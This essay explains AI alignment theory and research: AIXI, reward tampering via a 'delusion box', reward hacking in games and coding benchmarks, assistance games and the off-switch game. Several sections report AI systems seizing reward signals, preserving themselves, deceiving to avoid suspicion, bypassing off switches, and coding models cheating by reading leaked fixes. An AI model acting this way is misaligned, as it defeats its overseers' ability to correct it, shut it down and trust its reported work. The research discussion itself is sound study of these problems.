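AIXI and its environment take turns. In each cycle AIXI acts, then receives an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, which is a number. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its choice of action in a single line:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The terms have the following meanings:

- k is the current cycle and m is the last one in the agent's lifetime. In cycle k, the action is aₖ, the observation is oₖ and the reward is rₖ.
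- The bracket holds the total reward from now until the end.
- Each q is a computer program that could be the environment. The last sum includes only programs that would produce exactly the observations and rewards in question, given the agent's actions.
- ℓ(q) is the length of the program in bits. The weight 2^(−ℓ(q)) halves with every extra bit, so simpler environments count for more.
- The alternating maxima and sums describe planning. AIXI averages over what the environment might send back and assumes that it will choose the best action at each later cycle.

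Suppose only two programs fit everything AIXI has observed so far, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter one gets four times the weight of the longer one, or 80 percent of the total. An action that would bring a total reward of 5 in the environment the shorter program describes and 10 in the other has an expected total of 6. An action that would bring 7 and 0 has an expected total of 5.6, so AIXI takes the first action.

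AIXI is a form of expected utility maximization. In the textbook model, the designer supplies the agent's beliefs about the world, and Hutter specifies them with a rule that covers every computable environment. Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can finish the calculation. Hutter also defined a version that considers only programs up to a given length and running time, but the computation it needs doubles with every extra bit of length. Even the ideal version isn't guaranteed to do well in every environment. In one of Hutter's examples, the agent's first action leads either to "heaven", with a reward of 1 forever, or to "hell", with no reward forever, and an agent that knows nothing in advance cannot tell which action leads where.

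The model does not specify who sends the rewards. Hutter expected that people would eventually be the agent's environment and would use rewards to dictate what was good and what was wrong. But those people, and any equipment that delivers their rewards, are then part of the world the agent acts on.

### Taking over the reward signal

In 2011 the AI researchers Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau asked what agents modeled on AIXI would do if they could change their own inputs. Their paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, describes a "delusion box" that sits between the world and the agent's senses. The agent programs the box as part of its action, and the box can replace any input from the world. The box represents any physical means the agent might have of changing its inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that hands out rewards.

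An agent that maximizes its reward signal uses the box to set the signal to its highest value, 1. Ring and Orseau's argument compares two bounds. Let P be the probability the agent gives to the box existing, and let r be the average reward it expects from ordinary work. Trying the box brings at least P on average, even if the agent gets nothing when there is no box. Working normally brings at most P × r + (1 − P), even if rewards are perfect when there is no box. The box is certainly the better choice once

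P > 1 / (2 − r).

If ordinary work yields a reward of 0.5, the agent switches by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists, and if the reward is 0.9, by the time it is about 91 percent sure. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become as sure as the argument requires. They call their results statements supported by arguments because not all of them are full proofs.

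They considered three other agents. The first seeks a goal defined by what it observes, so it uses the box to produce the right observations sooner than it could without the box. The second earns utility by predicting its inputs correctly, so it uses the box to make them predictable. Both stop observing the real world as a result, whereas the reward maximizer only has to replace its reward and can still observe everything else. The third seeks knowledge of its environment and has no lasting use for the box, because the box hides that environment.

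Researchers often call this behavior wireheading, after experiments in the 1950s in which rats neglected food to stimulate the pleasure centers of their brains through a wire. A more general term is reward tampering. According to an entry on the forum LessWrong (2020), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued earlier than Ring and Orseau that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

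In a list of questions about a robot with an AIXI brain, Hutter wrote that the robot would probably not "take drugs", because death would make its long-term reward small, though he referred readers to Ring and Orseau's work. He did expect it to manipulate or threaten its teacher for more reward. The comparison with drugs is misleading because, unlike an addict who stops eating, an agent that maximizes reward over a long lifetime would secure its power supply as well as keep its reward signal at the maximum.

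### What the agent–environment boundary leaves out

AIXI's equation can represent reward tampering without any change. A world in which some action fixes the reward at 1 is another program q, and AIXI can learn that it lives in that world. But the equation doesn't allow for AIXI's death, because it assumes that AIXI will keep receiving inputs and choosing actions until cycle m, whatever happens in between. Ring and Orseau write that the usual setting unrealistically assumes that agents exist "outside" their environment. A real agent runs on a machine that somebody can unplug, damage or reprogram.

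Ring and Orseau placed the agent's code inside the environment, which could read and rewrite it. They compared a reward maximizer with an agent whose only aim was to keep its original code. In the special case where the only possible replacement was a program that did nothing useful, the two agents had identical best policies. The reward maximizer can get the highest reward at every step as long as its code stays intact, so its best policy is to preserve that code.

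Reward tampering can also lead to the self-preservation that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, but for a different reason. Omohundro's chess robot needs to keep running to win more games, while a reward maximizer that no longer pursues its task needs to keep running to receive more reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) extends the argument to an AI that cannot tamper with its reward yet but expects to be able to later. Such an AI would already have reasons to preserve itself and to deceive people, and it might behave well in the meantime to avoid suspicion.

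Even Ring and Orseau's mortal agent isn't fully part of its world. Its code sits inside the environment, but an infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs it. The model therefore includes the danger of the code being rewritten but omits the limits a physical machine would place on the agent's thinking.

### Utility defined over the world

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives simple notation for how the reward an agent receives can differ from the reward a person intended. A person with utility function u sees the state of the world, s, and issues the true reward u(s). The agent receives d(u(s)), where d represents any change to the reward between the person and the agent. Normally d leaves the reward unchanged, but if the agent rigs its sensor to report 1, d returns 1 for every state. An agent that maximizes the reward it receives therefore has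 an incentive to control d, while an agent that maximizes u(s) gains nothing by doing so and would lose useful information about the world.

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed an agent of the second type in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). The agent first infers a model of its environment from what it has seen and done, then calculates utility from the state of the world in that model. Omohundro had also wanted the chess robot's utility to depend on the world, and Hibbard showed how this could work for an agent that starts without a model.

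In one of Hibbard's two examples, the world has three hidden on-or-off variables that follow a repeating pattern, except that chance disturbs one of them 1 percent of the time. The agent can see two of the variables and scores a point whenever its action matches the third. It can also overwrite what it sees, but then it would miss the disturbances, lose track of the pattern and guess the third variable less accurately. The agent can predict this loss from its own model, so it keeps observing the world. Hibbard points out that this reason disappears if the world is perfectly predictable, because an agent with an accurate model no longer needs its senses.

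The examples show that an agent can maximize expected utility without wanting to delude itself, but Hibbard did not prove that any broad class of agents behaves this way. The proposal also makes the designer's job harder, because the designer must describe the valued thing before the agent has learned its model and hope that the description matches the right part of that model. Hibbard's example is a utility of 1 "when John Smith is healthy", which requires the agent to identify both John Smith and health. If it identifies health with a normal temperature reading, it has a reason to interfere with the thermometer. Another approach is to make the agent uncertain about the true utility function and have it treat rewards as evidence about that function.

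### Reward hacking in machine learning

By the mid-2010s, reinforcement learning had become good enough at video games and simulated robotics for such problems to appear in practice. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) listed "reward hacking" as one of five research problems and illustrated it with a cleaning robot. A robot rewarded for seeing no messes might close its eyes. If it were rewarded for using bleach, because good cleaning usually takes bleach, it might pour bleach down the drain. The second case is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people use it as a target. The paper used "reward hacking" for both tampering with the reward and exploiting a poorly chosen one, as most later writers do.

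The standard example of the second problem comes from CoastRunners, a video game in which players race speedboats around a course. The game awards points for hitting targets along the way, but not for progress around the course. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes a reinforcement learning agent that OpenAI trained on the score. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, the agent scored about 20 percent more on average than human players.

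The agent circled in the lagoon because training strengthened whatever earned points, and circling earned the most. It didn't have to understand that people wanted it to finish the race. The game awarded every point, and the agent never altered the score counter, so a better-protected reward signal would have made no difference.

### When a proxy is safe to optimize

A proxy is a measure that stands in for what people want. Two papers analyze mathematically when optimizing a proxy goes wrong.

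*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a world in which several attributes that people value compete for limited resources, and an AI optimizes a proxy that covers only some of them. The paper identifies conditions under which optimizing any such proxy indefinitely drives people's utility down without limit.

A hypothetical household robot has 10 hours a day to divide between cleaning and minding the family dog. The family's utility is the sum of the natural logarithms of the hours spent on each, but the robot's proxy reward counts only cleaning. The robot starts with 1 hour of cleaning and 9 hours with the dog, for a utility of about 2.2. As it shifts time into cleaning, the proxy rises throughout, while utility peaks at about 3.2 with 5 hours each, then falls to 2.2 at 9 hours of cleaning, about zero at 9.9 hours and −4.6 at 9.999 hours.

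The result depends on how far utility falls when the dog is completely neglected. If utility is instead the sum of the square roots of the hours, complete neglect leaves the family with about 3.2, a limited loss from 4 at the start and a peak of about 4.5. The result also depends on the assumption of shared resources, since more cleaning would do no harm if it took nothing away from the dog. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found that people can do better by updating the proxy as the agent works, which in this example would mean adding the dog to the proxy before its share of the hours became too small.

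In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy reward cannot be exploited. They called a proxy unhackable if no switch from one policy to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. Whether a proxy is unhackable depends on which policies are available.

Suppose the true reward is one point for each of squares A and B that ends up clean, and the proxy counts only A. If the cleaner must either clean a square for certain or leave it dirty for certain, the proxy is unhackable, meaning that raising the proxy never lowers the true reward. The proxy rises only when A goes from dirty to clean, which adds a true point, and B can lose at most one point at the same time. If the cleaner can act at random, the proxy becomes hackable. For example, one policy cleans A with probability 0.5 and B with probability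 0.9, and another cleans A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.1. Switching from the first to the second raises the expected proxy reward from 0.5 to 0.6 but halves the expected true reward, from 1.4 to 0.7.

Skalse and colleagues proved that proxy rewards are normally hackable, meaning that some change of policy raises the expected proxy reward but lowers the expected true reward. If the agent can choose any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. This is because expected total reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. Policies can vary continuously, so if two such sums rank them differently and neither is constant, some small change of policy raises one sum and lowers the other. If the agent can choose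 only from a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist.

The theorem guarantees that a bad switch exists, but not that training will make it. In the example, training on the proxy would push the cleaner toward always cleaning A and leave B to chance. A designer who learns that a proxy is hackable therefore has no guarantee against a bad switch, but still has to find out how the trained system behaves.

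### Coding models and hidden answers

Companies now use reinforcement learning on real software projects to train language models to program. In a typical task, the model gets a copy of a project and a description of a bug, and earns its reward when its changes pass a set of hidden tests. Developers usually build these tasks from bugs that somebody has already fixed. If they copy a project's full history and carelessly reset it to the version before the fix, the fix stays in the files, where a model can look it up.

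In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI, which runs several benchmarks for AI agents, measured how often this happens. They used language models to judge 3,810 runs that had passed their tests, and recorded a violation only when there was evidence of a specific exploit, of intent, and of a bearing on the grade. On the SWE-Bench Pro programming tasks that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and its later model Fable 5 both passed, they found violations on 24 percent for Opus 4.7 and 73 percent for Fable 5. For OpenAI's models, the figure rose from 2 percent for GPT-5.1 to 68 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures then fell to 11 percent for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and zero for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Many of the violations involved reading the solution in the project's history.

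A falling violation rate could mean that newer models no longer pass the tasks on which older ones cheated. Luo and colleagues checked this for Anthropic's models. Fable 5 had violations on 67 percent of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, so most of the decline remains when the comparison is limited to those tasks. But the models did not all have the same access to project histories and the internet, so the study can't separate a change in the models from a change in their access.

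How often a model hacks its reward depends on its opportunity to do so. Luo and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Arx and colleagues that OpenAI's o3 hacked its reward in 30.4 percent of runs on one set of tasks and 0.7 percent on another, possibly because it could see the scoring function in the first set. When Luo and colleagues repaired faulty tasks, they found that blocking the recorded exploit could still leave another way to get the same answer, much as Omohundro's robot found new ways to rob people after each new rule. Their final repairs still worked in new runs.

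In a November 2026 study, *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models 20 hard tasks from three large projects, including the Linux operating system, and ran each model three times per task. The models had no internet access, and Gui had deleted every later version of the code, so they had no opportunity to copy the answer. Nearly every model still looked for it, mostly on the hardest tasks and typically after an honest attempt had stalled. Some searched the project's history, then its raw storage, and finally the rest of the disk.

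Gui's definition of cheating is broad. It puts listing the machine's installed software packages in the most severe category, even though one of the 20 tasks is to repair a package and a programmer might list packages to do that. Gui argues that the models learned to search for answers as a shortcut in training environments that leaked them. That would explain why they search where there is nothing to find, but so would a simpler account, in which a model that is stuck searches in case the answer is available. The study observed the models only after training, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

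The best clue about how training affects reward hacking comes from comparing two related models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured how often language models exploited shortcuts in tasks that required tools, and reported rates from zero for two Claude models to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, compares R1-Zero's rate with the 0.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3, a sibling model without the same reinforcement learning. One pair of models is thin evidence, as the survey acknowledges, but the difference is in the direction one would expect if training on a score teaches models to exploit scores.

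*BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and judges classified the models' final solution as reward hacking in 57.1 percent of their decisions. Telling the models to do the work properly, through a prompt about the validity of the results, lowered the rate by only about 6 percentage points on average, and one model cheated more often with the prompt.

### Maximizers and systems selected by score

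An agent can exploit a bad measure without maximizing anything itself if its designer's search does the optimizing. Suppose the cleaner with a dump action follows a fixed table that assigns one of the four actions to each of its four possible percepts (A or B, clean or dirty). There are 256 such tables. If both squares start dirty and the cleaner starts on A, 21 of the tables make it collect dirt 500 times, and the rest make it collect dirt at most twice. A designer who tries 50 tables at random and keeps the one that collects the most dirt has about a 99 percent chance of ending up with a cleaner that dumps dirt. That cleaner has no goal, no model of the world and no knowledge of how it is scored.

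Reward exploitation requires only a score that favors the exploit and a search that finds it. This is enough to explain the CoastRunners boat, and it would also explain a coding model that learned to look up answers because doing so had passed tests in training. More capable systems find more exploits, but they need not be closer to the textbook's ideal of rationality.

Ring and Orseau's argument assumes more about the agent, which must value the reward signal itself, understand how the world produces it, and plan to take it over without ever having been rewarded for doing so. The agent need not be a perfect maximizer, because the gain from tampering can be large enough for a rough planner to notice. Training could also produce tampering more simply, if a system happened to change its reward during training and the higher reward reinforced the behavior. Predicting tampering by a system that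 has never done it requires assuming that the system pursues reward, which researchers dispute. The equivalence with a survival agent requires even stronger assumptions, because it concerns the best possible policy over a long future.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a flawed proxy can help or harm, depending on the amount of optimization. The family with the dog gains from the proxy until cleaning reaches 5 hours a day, and the loss grows without limit only if the robot keeps increasing cleaning toward 10 hours. The result is the same whether the increase comes from a maximizer's calculations or from a training process that keeps favoring higher scores. Skalse and colleagues' theorem compares pairs of policies and involves no optimizer, so it cannot predict where any particular training run will end.

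## How Russell and the textbook revised the model, 2009–2022

Between the third edition of their textbook in 2009 and the fourth in 2020, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig changed their definition of what AI researchers are trying to build. Russell came to believe that designers should stop giving machines fixed objectives. If a vacuum cleaner dumps dirt or a simulated boat circles in a lagoon, the designers can stop it, correct the scoring and start again, but he thought this would not work with more capable machines.

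### Risks in the third edition

The first edition ended with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?" Russell recalls in *Human Compatible* (2019) that he and Norvig mentioned good and bad outcomes there but reached no firm conclusion. By the time of the third edition, many people had begun to worry about superhuman AI, though few of them were mainstream AI researchers.

Section 26.3 of the third edition lists six risks, including unemployment, misuse and a loss of accountability. According to *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI*, a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, five of them get a paragraph or two each. The sixth, that success in AI might mean the end of the human race, gets three and a half pages.

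In those pages Russell and Norvig give three reasons an AI system might be more dangerous than ordinary software. First, it might misjudge the state of the world, as when a missile defense system detects an attack that isn't happening and launches a counterattack. Second, its designers might give it the wrong utility function. If they told it to minimize human suffering, the best decision by that measure would be to kill everyone as soon as possible, because people would suffer even in paradise. Third, its learning could lead it to behave in ways nobody intended. Russell and Norvig consider this last danger the most serious and cover it in the most depth.

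Russell and Norvig summarized a 2008 paper by Yudkowsky, who wanted designers to build in a desire not to harm humans from the start while recognizing that their designs might be flawed. They wrote that a fixed utility function would not be enough, because an AI built in 1800 with the morals of its day would now be fighting to bring back slavery. But an AI that revised its own utility function might notice that people excuse killing insects because insect brains are primitive, and conclude that it could kill people for the same reason.

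Russell and Norvig also repeated Omohundro's warning about chess programs and a similar thought experiment by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. A machine designed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, might take over all of Earth's resources to build more powerful computers for the job. They concluded that a program able to learn and alter itself needs safeguards, even if its only task is to play chess or prove theorems.

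That moral misidentifies the danger, which is that the objective of Minsky's machine gives no weight to anything except the proof. The machine needs only a plan in which more computers make a proof more likely, and it could follow such a plan without altering itself. In 2009, Russell and Norvig proposed safeguards around the standard model but did not change the model itself. The preface to the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence* lists the major changes to the book, and none of them concerns where objectives come from. Russell and Norvig do thank Omohundro and Yudkowsky there, among many others, for their comments.

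### The fourth edition's correction

The fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence* came out in 2020 with a 2021 copyright date. In the preface, Russell and Norvig (2021) explain that they used to define the goal of AI as creating systems that try to maximize expected utility, with human designers supplying the objective. They no longer assume that the objective is fixed or that the system knows it. The system "must learn what to maximize" and must behave acceptably while it is still learning.

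In the textbook's first chapter, Russell and Norvig call the standard model "probably not the right model in the long run", because it requires people to supply a complete objective. Chess comes with such an objective, but for driving someone has to work out the tradeoffs. Every trip carries some risk of injury, and a car whose only goal was safety would stay in the garage. Someone therefore has to decide how much risk a trip is worth, how far the car may annoy other drivers, and how hard it may brake with a passenger aboard. Researchers who get the objective wrong in a simulator can reset the system, but they may not be able to do so once it is deployed. Russell and Norvig expect the consequences of a wrong objective to get worse as systems become more intelligent.

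Even a chess machine becomes unsafe if it can reason about more than the board. It might blackmail its opponent, bribe spectators to rustle while the opponent is thinking, or hijack extra computing power. Russell and Norvig call this a logical consequence of making victory the machine's only objective. Eleven years earlier they had reported a similar worry as Omohundro's hypothesis, but now they asserted it themselves in the opening pages of an undergraduate textbook.

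Later in the first chapter of *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig quote the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire. They propose that a machine should try to achieve what people want while remaining uncertain about exactly what that is, instead of being given a definite purpose.

The revision changed little in the rest of the book. Russell and Norvig admit that almost all of its technical material still reflects the standard model, because almost all AI research does. A new section on unknown preferences takes up about four of the book's more than 1,000 pages. They still define a rational agent as one that acts to achieve the best expected outcome.

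### A definition borrowed from people

Russell defended the change at book length in *Human Compatible* and more briefly in the 2022 essay *If We Succeed*. In the essay, he traces the mistake to an idea that AI researchers took from human rationality, that a person acts intelligently by doing what can be expected to achieve that person's objectives. Researchers applied this idea to machines and then had to give the machines objectives. This works as long as the objectives are right, but it isn't rational for people to deploy such a machine when there is a significant chance that its objectives differ from theirs.

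On this view, a catastrophe would require only a very competent machine and people who could not specify completely and correctly what they wanted. The machine would not have to become conscious or invent its own goals. Russell's alternative is to build machines that pursue people's objectives. Because those objectives remain in people's heads, the machines must be uncertain about them and learn from what people choose, request, permit and leave undone.

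Russell finds it surprising that researchers took so long to consider uncertainty about the objective. In the 1980s they accepted that a machine could be unsure about the state of the world and the effects of its actions, but they still assumed that it knew its objective perfectly. They had some mathematical justification, because a machine that can never learn more about the true objective can replace the possible objectives with their average and behave exactly as it would with a single known objective. This shortcut fails when the machine can gather evidence about what people want while it is running.

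### Assistance games

Russell and his colleagues at Berkeley formalized the idea in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and now usually call it an assistance game. In the simplest version, one person and one robot act in a shared environment and try to maximize the same reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The robot starts with a probability for each reward function the person might have and updates these probabilities as it watches the person act.

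Suppose the household robot from the earlier example, which divides its day between cleaning and minding the dog, thinks it equally likely that the family cares more about the dog or about the floors. On Saturday morning, the family leaves the kitchen dirty and takes the dog to the park. If the robot expects a family that cares more about the dog to do this 80 percent of the time, and one that cares more about the floors to do it 20 percent of the time, it should now be 80 percent confident that this family cares more about the dog.

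Inferring a reward function from behavior in this way is called inverse reinforcement learning, and researchers were doing it well before 2016. In an assistance game, the person also knows the robot is there. A family that wanted the robot to learn about the dog's diet might open the food cupboard slowly and point to the right tin, which they would have little reason to do if nobody were watching. The robot should interpret this as teaching, not as an efficient way to feed a dog.

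Russell lists several results about robots that play such games well. A robot that doesn't know how much people value some feature of the world will generally avoid changing it. Even a robot that knows nothing about a person's preferences will take actions that give the person more options. The best-known result concerns the off switch.

### The off-switch game

Omohundro had argued that a robot with almost any goal would resist being switched off. Others replied that it would resist only if somebody programmed it to preserve itself. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) turned the dispute into a small mathematical problem.

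In the off-switch game, a robot considering an action moves first. It can act without waiting for the person, switch itself off for a payoff of zero, or announce its plan and wait for the person to allow the action or switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models the robot's uncertainty as a move by Nature, which draws the action's value at random and shows it only to the person.

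The fourth edition illustrates the game with a robot that might book an expensive hotel room for its busy owner. Suppose the booking is worth +10 to the owner with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The robot's options then have these expected values:

- Book at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- Switch itself off: 0.
- Wait for the owner: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Waiting is best because the owner allows the booking only when it is good. The robot waits because it is maximizing the owner's utility and the owner has information it lacks. It has no instruction to obey and places no value on the switch. If the owner presses the switch, the booking was a bad idea, and stopping the robot leads to a better outcome by the robot's own standard.

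Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the person always makes the right choice. Waiting is strictly better if the robot also assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. They define the robot's incentive to wait as the difference in expected utility between waiting and the next best option, which here is 6. The proof follows the same logic as the standard theorem in decision theory that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent who uses it properly.

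The advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. The last column of the table shows the value of waiting when the owner makes the wrong choice 10 percent of the time, whatever the stakes.

| Probability that the booking is good | Book at once | Switch itself off | Wait for a perfect judge | Wait for an owner who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 4.6 |
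| 0.95 | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 8.45 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 8.89 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 9 |

When the robot is certain that the booking is right, an owner who never makes mistakes can tell it nothing new, so booking at once and waiting are equally good. If the owner sometimes makes mistakes, a certain robot does better by bypassing the switch. With an owner who errs 10 percent of the time, the robot prefers to book at once even when it is only 95 percent sure.

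Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic model of error, in which people make more mistakes when less is at stake, and found the same tension between the robot's confidence and the person's reliability. They did not think a robot should always defer to people; for example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not give the toddler an off switch.

The person's choice also has to depend on the value of the action. If the person pressed the switch at random, waiting could never beat the better of the other two options. In this respect the game differs from a 2015 approach by Soares and colleagues, who tried to add a term to an agent's utility function that would make it accept shutdown without otherwise changing its behavior. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, that approach at best produced an agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching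 itself off.

In the fourth edition, Russell and Norvig summarize the result too broadly. It concerns one source of deference in one kind of game, but they write that a machine has a positive incentive to let people switch it off if and only if it is uncertain about the human objective. A robot that thinks the booking is worth either +5 or +15 is uncertain and still has no reason to wait, since it would go ahead in both cases. And a machine whose utility function rewarded it for being switched off would have a positive incentive without any uncertainty.

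### What the proposal keeps

Russell describes the standard model as an extreme special case of the new one, in which people can specify their objectives completely and correctly. The mathematics shows how close the two are. In an assistance game, the robot picks the action a with the highest value of

Σ(θ) P(θ) Σ(s) P(s | a, θ) U(s, θ)

where s ranges over the possible outcomes and θ over the possibilities for what the person wants. This is the usual expected utility with one more average, over θ. If the outcome of an action doesn't depend on θ, the robot can average U over θ first, and the formula turns back into the standard one. Waiting for the owner is different because θ determines whether the owner presses the switch. In the hotel example, a robot that averaged first would value the booking at −2, note that the owner allows it 60 percent of the time, and value waiting at −1.2. The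 correct value is 6.

The robot in the off-switch game is a textbook maximizer that satisfies all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Russell makes similar assumptions about people, whose objectives he defines as preferences among lotteries over complete futures. Unlike the agent in the earlier model, the robot maximizes the person's utility function and is uncertain what that function is.

Russell's proposal leaves most of Omohundro's reasoning intact. An assistance robot still has good reason to protect itself from lightning and thieves, because it can't help anyone once it is broken, and to acquire more computing power, because that would help it serve its owner better. But it doesn't resist interference that carries information about what its owner wants. The proposal also assumes that designers have built a machine that maximizes the owner's utility. It addresses the gap between what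 people want and what they write down, but gives no reason to expect that training will produce such a machine.

### If the robot's model is wrong

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), Ryan Carey objected that a robot can learn only about possibilities its designers included. He described several small scenarios in which a mistake in the programmed reward function removes the robot's reason to obey a shutdown command.

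The hotel example can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the programmers allow only two values for the booking, +5 and +15, each equally likely, but the true value is −20 for a reason they never considered. The robot also assumes that its owner makes the wrong choice 10 percent of the time. When the owner objects, the objection is a mistake under both hypotheses, so the robot learns nothing from it. However many times the owner objects, the robot still expects 10 from booking at once and 9 from waiting.

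The natural reply is to have the robot consider more possibilities. If it starts by giving the −20 outcome a 1 percent chance and a value of +10 a 99 percent chance, the expected value of booking is 9.7. One objection from the owner lowers that to 7.5, and a second lowers it to −3.5 if the owner's errors are independent, so the robot gives up the plan. But the robot has to hear these objections before it acts. When it is 99 percent confident that booking is worth +10, it would rather book at once than wait for an owner who errs 10 percent of the time, so it might never give the owner a chance to object.

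Russell attaches a condition of this kind to one of his results. He writes that a robot that plays an assistance game well won't leave people worse off, under certain assumptions about which reward functions it considers possible and how biased its initial beliefs are. Carey wanted a guarantee that depends on less, such as the correctness of one small module that engineers can verify, instead of the robot's entire model of human preferences. He also described difficulties with simple ways of achieving this. Carey's scenarios don't show how often real designers would make such mistakes, but an off switch exists largely to deal with mistakes, so failing when they occur is a serious weakness.

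### When there is nothing left to learn

The robot defers because it can learn from doing so. As it learns, that reason disappears, as in the last row of the table. Yudkowsky called this the problem of fully updated deference. A very capable robot might reach that point without asking anyone, by studying records of past human behavior.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept the conclusion and do not regard it as a defect. A robot that knows exactly what an action is worth to a person already knows what it should do. If it expects the person to choose badly, it should prevent the mistake, which is why the toddler is better off without the switch.

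This reply is convincing if the robot's knowledge is real. But a robot with a badly wrong model can be just as confident, so neither the robot nor its owner can use its confidence to tell the two cases apart. The robot would then see little reason to respect the switch when its owner most needed it. Carey's objection is therefore more basic, because ending deference would do little harm if designers could ensure that the robot's beliefs about people were accurate.

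### Whether preferences are the right target

Russell acknowledges that it is hard to infer people's preferences from their behavior. If a machine assumed that chess players were perfectly rational, it would conclude that the loser of a game had wanted to lose. Russell argues that to interpret such mistakes correctly, a machine needs to understand how people actually think, including how they break large projects into smaller tasks. It also needs some way to weigh the interests of different people, some of whom want bad things for others.

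Preferences also change over time, so a machine that tried to satisfy them might gradually make them easier to satisfy. Russell compares this to the way culture and propaganda lead people to accept existing structures of power. In the fourth edition, he and Norvig add that people may not have consistent preferences.

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), arguing that preferences are the wrong target. A preference shows that someone ranks one option above another, but leaves out the reasons and values behind the ranking. Some values may also be impossible to measure on a common scale, in which case no single utility function can represent them. They propose that an AI system should instead follow norms suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that all stakeholders should negotiate those norms.

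Russell could answer part of this objection by pointing out that he uses the word "preference" broadly. A preference between complete futures can take in fairness, promises and how decisions are made, as well as what people end up with. This lets the model include many kinds of values, but it doesn't answer the claim that some of them have no common scale. A robot that is uncertain about its owner's utility function still assumes that the owner has one. If the owner has never settled how to compare a career with a friendship, there is no correct number for the robot to learn, however long it observes.

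People can also make mistakes when they write norms down or teach them by example. An assistant that followed a badly drafted norm to the letter would repeat the mistake that Russell found in the standard model. Designers who adopt the proposal by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could still make the assistant uncertain about the norms and have it ask when a case is unclear. This would keep that part of Russell's idea without assuming that people have utility functions.

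## Whether consistent choice implies goal-directed behavior, 2012–2025

Russell's assistance robot is uncertain about its objective, but like the agents Omohundro and Bostrom started from, it picks actions to bring about outcomes. From 2012 onward, critics asked why a highly capable AI would have to be such an agent. A common answer was that any AI that chooses consistently must maximize expected utility, and that a maximizer steers the world toward its goals. Mathematics supports the first claim, but the second doesn't follow from it.

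### Tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, raised the question while deciding whether to recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) pointed out that Google Maps plans routes far better than he could, but does not pursue any goal. It scores several routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore.

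Karnofsky described two programs, an agent and a tool, that both calculate which action would maximize some parameter, given a fixed body of data. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool displays it along with its likely effects and the alternatives that also scored well. If more data would improve the result, the tool can recommend collecting some. Programmers can leave out the execution wherever they can separate it from the calculation. A tool can therefore contain an explicit maximization without being an agent, because it does not act on the result.

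He also thought Omohundro had assumed the point at issue by defining an AI as a system with goals, a definition that leaves out systems that only answer questions.

Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) appeals to the discussion of AI risk in Russell and Norvig's textbook, not to the book's definition of a rational agent. Karnofsky had complained that the institute had published almost nothing about tool AI. Yudkowsky answered that the idea was not obvious enough for the omission to count as negligence, and noted that the textbook's discussion doesn't mention it either.

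Yudkowsky's main technical objection was that showing the user a plan is also an action with effects. A superhuman planner can't show the user everything it considered, so some part of the program has to select an explanation. If it selects by predicting how the user will react, it is optimizing the user's reactions. He borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program predicts a certain and early death, the patient gives up and dies, and the disease is gone at no cost.

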